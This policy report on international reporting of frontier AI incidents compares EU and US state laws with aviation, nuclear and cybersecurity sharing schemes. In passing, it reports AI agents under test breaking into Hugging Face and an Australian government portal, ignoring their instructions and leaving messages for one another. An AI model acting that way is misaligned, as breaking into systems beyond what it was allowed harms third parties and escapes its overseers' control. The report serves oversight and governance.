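The AI Act sets no reporting deadline in days for these models. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance, as the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission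 published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| Law | Who reports | To whom | By when | What stays confidential | May the authority tell a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Trade secrets, business information, security interests | Yes, if it has a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or a member state |
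| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Reports are exempt from public records requests | No express power |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Reports are exempt from public records requests | Unclear; it may tell "other governmental entities" |
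| Illinois law | Frontier developers | A state agency and the attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Reports are exempt from public records requests | No express power |

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California and New York define a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Smaller developers must report too, but only large developers face fines under these laws. In those two states, a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois.

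Members of the public can send reports too, so a company in Hugging Face's position could report an attack by an unknown agent. But the three state offices only have to review developers' reports, and may leave the rest unread.

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. A 72-hour rule that covered such an event would have given the company until 8 July to report it, the first day of the period in which agents broke into Hugging Face. Under California's fifteen-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in.

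### Whether a report may leave the country

SB 53 lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list omits foreign governments, but the act does not forbid officials to tell them, so a lawyer might argue that they can. But officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they send a report anywhere, and few would want to risk a company's secrets on that argument. Illinois has almost the same list and tells officials to consider the same risks.

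Both states can pass a report to the federal government, and neither sets conditions on what federal officials then do with it. The legal route for a report from California's government to Australia's therefore goes through federal officials, and neither state's law requires them to forward it.

New York's act is looser, allowing the new office to send reports to "other governmental entities", which the act does not define. The office may consider the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. A foreign regulator could fit this wording, and New York's financial regulators already deal with foreign bank supervisors. But the developer would have less protection. The act exempts a forwarded report from New York's public records law, but that law does not bind an office in another country. The New York office also may consider trade secrets before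 it forwards a report but does not have to, as California's officials do.

Only the European law expressly provides for sharing information with other countries. The European Union's *Article 78* lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. It also preserves the authorities' power to issue warnings and cooperate across borders. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists what officials must protect, including intellectual property, trade secrets, public and national security, and criminal proceedings.

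Somebody still has to negotiate those arrangements. It is also uncertain whether a Californian emergency office would count as another country's regulator. Most of the companies that have to report are American, but Europe has the clearest legal power to share their reports abroad.

### Seven changes that GovAI wants

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposes changes to the American and European laws. He notes that the public learned about the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI developers, the companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. He infers from this that the reporting laws that already existed in several places have serious gaps. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU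 law requires neither an independent investigation nor that developers routinely share what they learn.

Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reports to near misses, which developers can easily keep quiet.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The agents that reached Hugging Face were taking a test.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The outside study of the Hugging Face agents depended on OpenAI's invitation.
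4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face published its warning without knowing whose model had attacked it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough to support an investigation, and that systems of several agents are especially hard to reconstruct.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which are legal promises that a report made in good faith will not be used against the reporter within stated limits. Kara hopes they will bring candid reports in early.
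7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and make sure that the whole industry hears the lessons.

The seventh recommendation would change the most for other companies, because it makes someone responsible for turning a report into a warning. Without it, an authority can receive every report on time and file them all without warning anyone. The third would also help, because outsiders can believe a warning more readily when the company at fault didn't write the only account of the incident.

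Kara's seven recommendations are mostly about making reports complete and useful within one jurisdiction. None deals directly with governments informing each other, so a legislature could adopt them all and still leave its officials unsure whether they may contact their counterparts abroad.

### The American federal process

The US government began building its own reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications. The White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must report any incident with their models and repair the damage immediately. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official who oversees research and engineering, to design a process. Developers would use it to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and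 other incidents, according to Hoefer.

The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The agencies advise developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The practices also set up channels for developers to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

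A company that followed this advice would have much better evidence than OpenAI's responders had in July, or at least find it faster. But the practices are voluntary, and no statute clearly supports the task force's "must". Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such events. Developers may well comply anyway, since few want a dispute with the White House, but a later administration could drop the demand as quickly as this one made it.

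The federal process could matter a great deal to other countries, because California and Illinois both allow their reports to go to the federal government, which has long-standing intelligence links with its allies. Michael's position may affect which countries benefit. A defence official can warn close military partners through secure channels. But if officials treat incident reports as defence secrets, they may find it harder to warn a hospital regulator in a country outside those alliances, even when its hospitals use the same model.

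### How national security teams warn each other

Computer security teams have the longest experience of this kind of exchange. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the first computer emergency response team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. Other institutions and countries created their own teams, but these worked together poorly when another worm spread in October 1989. In 1990 the teams formed FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has several hundred members around the world.

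Members of FIRST get to know each other, and new teams need sponsors among the existing ones. Members also share standards, such as the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message. An analyst who traces an attack to a server in Brazil can therefore reach someone there who will take the message seriously. FIRST does not collect incident reports centrally.

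A typical exchange needs very little information. Suppose a bank tells its national team about an intrusion. The team extracts the address of the attacker's server and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file, and sends them to the team in the country where the server is. That team asks the hosting company to shut the server down, and neither of them needs to know the bank's name. Hugging Face had the same kind of evidence, namely the name of a server and an account on an outside service.

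A 2016 European Union directive created the CSIRTs Network, which joins the member states' computer security incident response teams with CERT-EU, the team that serves the EU's own institutions. A team could ask another about an incident that might affect its own country. But the directive limited such discussions to information that was not commercially sensitive, and a team could refuse if talking might harm an investigation.

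NIS2, which replaced the original NIS directive in 2022, is stricter. An important company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the national authority must inform the other affected states without undue delay, while protecting the company's commercial interests. Supporters of mandatory reporting want nearly the same system for AI.

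Reviews of these arrangements have been fairly critical. The European Commission evaluated the first directive in 2020 and concluded that member states did not systematically share information with one another. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors found that some EU bodies did not always tell CERT-EU promptly about vulnerabilities and significant incidents, even though they shared a legal system and were not commercial rivals.

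An information-sharing programme can depend heavily on one contributor. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs an automated service through which agencies and companies exchange technical signs of attacks. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that between 2020 and 2022 participation fell by more than half and the volume of shared data by over 90%. CISA said the volume dropped mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

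NIS2 was partly a response to the first directive's failures, and its stricter duties may yet produce better results. Arrangements outside Europe are less developed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of mostly Chinese institutions with several foreign experts, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and sharing risk information across borders was among the clearest gaps. The assessment used public information, so it would have missed undisclosed cooperation between security agencies.

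National teams could already pass on AI warnings that consist of server addresses and stolen passwords. They are less prepared to explain why an agent ignored its instructions, or to judge whether another company's model would do the same. To do that, they would need their own AI specialists or a developer willing to help.

### From one capital to the next

Even if all the current laws had been in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal on 18 June, Albanese would most likely still have had to wait for information from OpenAI. The American state laws would probably not have required a report, because the event caused no deaths or injuries and exposed no personal information. If OpenAI had reported it to California anyway, the report would have reached Australia only if a state official chose to tell the US federal government and a federal official chose to tell the Australian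 government. The EU's AI Office could have shared confidential details only under a suitable arrangement with Australia.

A duty to notify the government of the country where the harm occurred would have been more direct. Australia could try to impose one itself, but most countries have little power over the companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions where nobody develops the most advanced models. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. The reporting duties mostly used channels set up for other purposes, and applied to businesses that deploy AI or that regulators already supervised. A bank, for example, might have to report a model's failure, but the model's developer in another country usually did not have to.

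These governments mostly have to wait for the US federal government, California or the EU to require a report and then share it. That is much better than waiting to read about an incident in the press, but it depends on the goodwill of another government's officials.

The same company may also have to report to several authorities at once. From January 2027, a large American developer that has a serious incident could have to send one report to New York and two to Illinois within 72 hours, one to California within 15 days and one to Brussels within two to 15 days. Michael's federal process may add another. The people who understand the incident would have to help write these reports while still trying to stop it.

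This burden looks small for developers reporting to American states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised, and in effect a national standard. The laws' wording supports this, as each state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The report is about a page long, and the developer can amend it later. All three laws also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if the state designates one. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

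The gap between America and Europe is wider. The state laws let officials recognise federal rules but not foreign ones, so a report that met EU requirements would not count towards California's. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found that the two systems differ in the kinds of harm they cover: SB 53's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in EU law. Terms vary even within Europe. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", which several other European laws use in different ways.

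Europe has shown how to remove some of the duplication. The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. The Commission proposed that companies in sectors that already have an equivalent duty, for example under NIS2, use the AI Act's channel only for violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. American states could do something similar by accepting a copy of the European report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that preceded SB 53, called harmonisation across jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers.

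A harder problem is that a company can meet a reporting duty while disclosing little. A date and a short plain statement will alert an official but won't help another developer fix anything. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommended penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, independent auditors who could help detect it, and money for governments to build the expertise to use the reports they receive. New York and Illinois will charge large developers to cover the cost of running their schemes, which may pay for some of that expertise. New York in particular will need it, because it has given the job to a department that supervises banks and insurers.

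The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and began looking into the incident, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report it. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, said on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Commission wins, other developers will have a strong reason to send fuller reports, but if it loses because the incident falls outside the Act's definition of what must be reported, they may conclude that OpenAI disclosed too much.

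From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Agents from four leading developers have broken into other people's systems, but Fischer and Presta think none of these break-ins so far has clearly met the legal definition of a critical safety incident. The first summary could therefore be almost empty, even though it covers the year in which they happened.

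## Give confidential reports to a neutral international body

A developer that tells its rivals about a failure may lose customers to them, and one that tells a regulator risks a fine. Supporters of a neutral international body want to give companies a safer place to report failures. The body would not sell AI or have the power to punish anyone. Its staff would remove the names from each report, compare it with reports from other countries, and publish whatever others could use.

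The break-ins of 2026 are a good argument for a neutral international body. Its analysts, with reports from both Anthropic and Meta, could have recognised the test-environment fault the two companies shared and warned the environment's other users without naming either company. Hugging Face could also have given the analysts its server name without having to join a developers' forum.

Countries without a leading AI developer would benefit most from such a body. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Singapore's digital minister warned that countries may come to rely on AI systems they do not control and cannot fully inspect. She said that when one of these systems fails, policymakers may have little view of how it works. A body with many member countries could warn these countries directly, without waiting for the United States or the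 European Union.

### Singapore's proposal

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a reporting pilot on 28 October 2026, at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. He pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments everywhere use them. Wong wanted the pilot to also collect reports of the serious failures and near misses that users run into, many of which no law requires anyone to report.

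Participants would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports, and use the pilot to "test what works, identify the practical difficulties, and build confidence", as AsiaOne quoted Wong. They would consider a wider system only after that. Taking part would be voluntary, and any exchange would have to respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

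Categories should come first, because nobody can add up two countries' reports if they classify the same event differently. The OECD and OT-ISAC, for example, classified the Hugging Face break-in differently.

Including users is probably the best part of the plan. A hospital whose AI system invents a drug dose can describe what happened without giving away the developer's secrets, because it doesn't know them. It also doesn't know why the system failed, and its staff may wonder whether they made a mistake. If twelve hospitals in five countries describe the same error, the developer has a problem to investigate. But users see only what happens after a model reaches them, so no customer could have reported the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in.

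The pilot would not create a neutral body, at least at first. Wong spoke of participating countries collecting and exchanging information, but did not say who would hold it. On 12 October he called for a different institution, an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements, as Zaidi (2026) reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*. A company would hesitate to report a near miss to its auditor, so the watchdog and the collector of reports would probably have to be separate organisations.

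Governments were also pressing the developers directly. The closed-door request to Anthropic and OpenAI came a day after Wong's watchdog speech, at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore. According to Ng, officials wanted faster reporting and more openness when someone uses AI systems to carry out cyberattacks and breaches. A voluntary pilot for users would do little to speed up those reports, since the developer is often the first to know.

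### What followed

Finland and Norway responded politely to the proposal but did not commit to it. In a joint statement after the meeting, they said experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety and security. EconoTimes reported that they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

Sharing incident reports already had plenty of support. More than twenty leaders, including Wong, had backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked governments for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. It also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Receiving incident reports was not among the institution's proposed tasks.

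Two days later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked a UN Security Council meeting for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. At the same meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also asked for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new threats.

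The most detailed text was the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November. The signatories recognised the value of aligning their incident categories and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase broad enough to include many near misses. They were much more cautious about a new institution, and agreed only on the value of exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

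The leaders of nine countries signed, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, so the victim and the source of the July break-in have made the same commitment. Singapore, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados by urging governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. He said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to take up the proposal. Singapore's pilot has no public start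 date, host or list of participants.

### What the OECD can already collect

Wong asked governments to build on existing work, and the OECD has done the most. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework, essentially a standard form with 29 items covering the date and description of the event, the severity and type of harm, the people affected, and the AI system and its task. Only a few items are compulsory, so a country can use the form without rewriting its laws. Singapore's pilot could adopt much of it and save months of negotiation over categories.

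The OECD also runs the incident monitor that lists the Hugging Face break-in. Its software scans news stories from around the world, groups those that seem to describe the same event, and sorts the events by kind of harm and industry. Anyone can search the results for free, so an official can find out roughly, within minutes, whether AI fraud is spreading or which industries have the most trouble.

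The monitor's dependence on the press limits it severely. It can't include near misses that companies keep to themselves, and heavier news coverage can look like a rise in incidents. It can easily miss events in countries with few journalists or in languages the software handles badly. News stories also rarely explain what caused an incident. No newspaper knew about the trouble inside OpenAI in early July 2026, so the monitor could not have warned anyone.

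The reporting framework doesn't solve this problem, because it is only a voluntary form, and the OECD has no staff who receive confidential reports and question the people who sent them. Companies that follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI send the OECD reports, but these describe their safety procedures and are public. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, seems to want to go further. According to Digital Watch's summary of a policy discussion, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, he named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now.

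### How pilots report their own mistakes

Singaporean minister Teo suggested in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation, as Lee (2026) reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Wong, also a minister, used the same comparison for his pilot programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States is the aviation scheme closest to what supporters of a neutral body want.

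It exists because one airline did not pass a warning to another. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

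The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the reports to NASA, the space agency, which knew a great deal about flying and had no power over pilots. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes an event on a NASA form. The person's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
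2. At least two analysts, typically with long experience as pilots or controllers, read the report within a few days. They can telephone the sender to fill in gaps.
3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They do not say who told them.
4. NASA returns the strip to the sender as proof of filing and keeps no record of the name.
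5. The analysts remove other identifying details, such as the airline, and add the report to a public database. They also publish a monthly bulletin of lessons.

In return, the FAA may not use a report to punish the pilot who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

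NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in all. It says it has never revealed a sender's identity. The reports can't show how common a mistake is, because filing is voluntary and pilots who fear a penalty have the most reason to file. But a single good description of a confusing runway sign is enough to get the sign changed.

This system is American, but other countries run similar ones. Accidents involving more than one country come under rules attached to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the operator's home country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, all of which may send experts to take part. Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and try to finish within a year. The investigation's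 only purpose is to prevent another accident, and courts and police have to establish blame separately.

AI rules modelled on those for plane crashes would have put Australia in charge of investigating the intrusion into its health statistics portal, with American experts helping. But Australia did not know about the intrusion, whereas a government learns of a plane crash at once. The rules would therefore have to start by requiring the developer to report the incident.

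A good investigation doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it in time. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators worked with American experts, and within weeks pilots and regulators around the world had been warned that a faulty sensor could push the aircraft's nose down, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 another 737 Max crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The same software had pushed the nose down in both crashes.

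### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry also learned from failing to pass on warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and survived. Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and part of the core melted. American utilities responded by founding an institute to inspect one another's plants.

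After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the idea spread abroad. In 1989, operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant now belongs to it, including those in Russia, China and the United States.

WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of perhaps twenty experienced people from other plants, many of them foreign, spends two or three weeks at a site. They watch shifts in the control room, walk through the plant, interview staff and compare what they find with the members' shared standards. Then they tell the plant's managers and the head of the company where the plant falls short. The plant draws up a plan to correct the problems, and a smaller team returns about two years later to check. Plants used to have a review at least every six years, but members shortened the interval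 to four years after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

WANO gives the report to the operator and doesn't publish it. This lets reviewers be blunt, and lets managers show them problems they would hesitate to show a journalist. But it also means the public has to trust that the reviews are as tough as WANO says.

Members also send WANO incident reports. Its staff look for patterns, circulate the lessons, and issue recommendations for the most serious ones. At the next peer review, the visiting team checks whether the plant has carried out those recommendations. These checks help because in most sharing schemes a recipient can read a warning and do nothing. NASA's analysts can't make such checks in aviation.

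### Why operators take part, and whether developers would

Nuclear operators share incident information because an accident at one plant can force others to close. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors, although it faced little risk of the kind of tsunami that caused the accident. People in the American industry described their companies as hostages of each other. A utility in Ohio also doesn't usually compete with one in France for customers, so it loses little by admitting a mistake.

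American operators have a financial reason too. The insurer that covers damage to their plants requires them to belong to the industry's institute and considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad review costs them money even though the reviewers can't fine anyone. Pilots face more personal pressure, because they want to keep their licences and would be on board in an accident.

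AI developers face a weaker version of this. Meta, Google and Anthropic all had to answer questions after the Hugging Face break-in, so one company's failure brings scrutiny to the rest. If governments reacted to a much worse incident by restricting every advanced model, developers would have nearly the same reason to watch each other as nuclear operators do. So far, though, a customer who loses confidence in one developer can move to another. American developers need no operating licence for their models, and no insurer has comparable power over them.

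Tan Kiat How, another Singaporean minister, said in September that countries need communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense", Lee reported. Nuclear operators kept such channels open during the Cold War, but they were only political rivals. AI developers are commercial rivals as well, and some of their governments also see AI as a contest. Large customers might be able to supply the missing pressure to take part. If governments and banks bought AI only from developers that accepted peer reviews, a developer that refused would lose sales.

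### Paying for the body and finding it a home

Neutrality depends partly on who pays. The FAA funds NASA's reporting system, so a regulator can fund confidential reporting as long as someone else reads the reports. Nuclear operators fund WANO, which gives them a reason to care about its work but also makes outsiders suspect it is too lenient. An AI body funded by three or four developers would struggle if one of them withdrew. Money from many governments would be safer, especially if they committed it for several years, because a body that has to request funds every year can't easily risk offending its funders.

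Choosing a host is harder. The OECD already has a reporting form, an incident monitor and staff, but neither China nor Singapore is a full member. A UN agency could admit every country, but companies might therefore refuse to send it details of a model's weaknesses. Singapore has reasonable relations with both the United States and China, and its proposal for small groups of willing countries could produce results before the UN agrees on a mandate.

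A court or security service in the body's host country could demand its files. An agreement with that country could give the files legal immunity, which many international organisations have for theirs. NASA's approach is simpler. It removes names from its files, so its staff can't hand them over.

### Anonymity among a handful of companies

NASA can keep a pilot who reports an incident anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are too few leading AI developers to hide which one filed a report, even if careful editing removes some of the technical details.

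The aviation database leaves out the pilot and the airline but usually keeps the type of aircraft, because a warning about a Boeing 737 is of little use if it doesn't name the aircraft. This means the manufacturer can be identified. An AI body could likewise name the model but not a hospital that used it. Thousands of organisations use each leading model, so the hospital would be hard to identify.

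Developers would need something closer to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), where members know whose plant had the accident and agree to keep the details among themselves. The body could give other developers a full account and the public a short warning. Being identified would be less comfortable for the reporting developer than anonymity, and would make a safe harbour more important.

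Confidential reporting may protect individual employees only partly. An engineer who saw AI agents leaving messages for one another in May might have reported it to a body like the one NASA runs for aviation. But perhaps only twenty colleagues knew about the test, and a manager who read the published version might work out who wrote it. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns without retaliation. These would help if they also protect employees whose names leak out.

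### When the failure was deliberate

A promise not to punish makes sense for honest mistakes, since punishing them mostly teaches people to hide them. It makes much less sense for a company that knowingly skips a safety test or hides a dangerous result to protect a product launch. If filing a report gave such a company immunity, the body would be helping it escape the consequences.

Aviation deals with this by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations from the protection. At OpenAI, the same rule would have protected a report about the agents' messages in May or the alert on 27 June. It would not have covered the break-in, which harmed another company and needed an open investigation. US airlines must also report accidents to a separate government investigator, and the confidential system does not replace that duty. A neutral AI body would need similar laws alongside it.

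A neutral body also has trouble finding misconduct, because it depends on what people choose to tell it or show its reviewers. In 2002 the Japanese utility TEPCO, a member of WANO, admitted that its staff had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years. Peer reviewers had not exposed this. The case began in 2000, when an inspector who had worked at one of the plants for a contractor wrote to the Japanese regulator. The regulator took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime it gave his name to TEPCO.

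## Share only with close allies, or with rival states too

Somebody has to decide which countries may read incident reports, whether a developers' group, a regulator or an international body collects them. China is the hard case because it has the most advanced developers outside the United States, and American officials accuse several of them of copying American models.

### The case for staying among allies

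Suppose American intelligence learns that hackers have copied a developer's model weights. A useful warning would describe what the investigators found, such as the servers the hackers used. If the hackers work for a foreign government that receives the warning, that government learns how much the investigators know and which servers to abandon.

Sharing accounts of dangerous capabilities carries a different risk, because a full account of a test is partly a set of instructions. To find out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, testers have to learn how to get the dangerous answers out of it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that leaked results could point a competitor towards research it hadn't thought promising. Companies might also stop confiding in a government institute that shared their secrets, unless a law required them to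 continue.

Allied governments already have staff and secure lines for this work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, has a centre for protecting AI systems from attack and theft. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, it works with industry and the intelligence agencies, and its tasks include countering vulnerabilities that affect America's allies. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

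China, by contrast, might use a warning about an unfixed flaw to attack systems that still had it. American officials would also struggle to tell whether China was sharing anything comparable in return, and they have little reason to assume so now. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation.

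### How allies pass on a secret

The closest intelligence partnership is the Five Eyes, in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications since the early Cold War. It depends on originator control, the rule that a recipient must get the supplier's consent before passing information on.

Suppose the NSA tells its British counterpart, GCHQ, that the stolen weights passed through a data centre in Norway. The NSA's report is marked with the countries that may read it, and Norway isn't one of them, so GCHQ must ask the NSA before passing the information to the data centre. The NSA may refuse, agree, or supply a shorter version that leaves out the theft and the source and lists only the network addresses to look for. Intelligence officers call this shorter text a tear line, because it used to sit at the bottom of the page, where the reader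 could tear it off. With the tear line, the Norwegian engineers can block the addresses without knowing why.

Britain has changed its law to protect information shared by allies. In 2010 an English court made the British government publish seven paragraphs on what American officials had told it about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The United States had warned that publication could affect what it shared in future. In 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures. A country that agreed not to disclose AI warnings without the sender's consent might likewise have to keep them from its own courts and public.

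Anyone who reads the full report also needs a security clearance, which a government grants after checking a person's finances, contacts and past. The check often takes months, and many AI engineers are citizens of countries outside the alliance, including China. Engineers who could understand a report about a misbehaving model may therefore never get permission to read it, leaving it to officers who may not understand it.

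An alliance channel is also limited to what at least one member government already knows. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, but it learned about the intrusion into its health statistics portal from OpenAI.

### What the AI institutes share

National AI institutes, rather than intelligence agencies, do much of the technical work on AI risk. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models together, exchange staff and share what they learned about capabilities and risks. Later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is called the AI Security Institute.

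A wider group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members develop and compare ways of testing advanced models. They have run joint tests, for example to see whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The network's work does not include collecting incident reports, and China is not a member.

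Thurnherr's paper dates from March 2025 and uses the older names. For each kind of information that might be worth sharing, she asks whether it could contain sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both is no, she says the American and British institutes should share it with the whole network. If the risks are unclear, they should decide case by case, and if they are clear, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally.

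| Information | Her advice | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from running an institute, and its research plans | Share | Saves others from duplicating work |
| Standards for evaluating models | Share | Helps newer institutes run and interpret tests |
| Standards for managing risk | Share | Builds agreement on how likely and how serious a risk is |
| Evaluation software, such as Britain's Inspect | Share | Lets other institutes contribute sooner |
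| Definitions of an AI incident | Share | Prepares the way for international reporting |
| Early safety and evaluation research | Case by case | Avoids duplication, but may reveal how to improve capabilities |
| Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Case by case | Improves foresight, but may show criminals which model to steal |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Case by case | Lets more institutes run tests, but may teach misuse |
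| Results of tests before release, shared after release | Case by case | Builds trust between institutes, but may upset the developer |
| Results of tests after release | Case by case | Same considerations |
| Reports of cyber incidents at leading developers | Withhold | Could expose weaknesses that help thieves steal a model |
| Results of tests before release, shared before release | Withhold | Could reach commercial or political rivals |
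| Access to unreleased models | Withhold | Same considerations |
| Weights, private datasets, algorithms and development know-how | Withhold | Same considerations |

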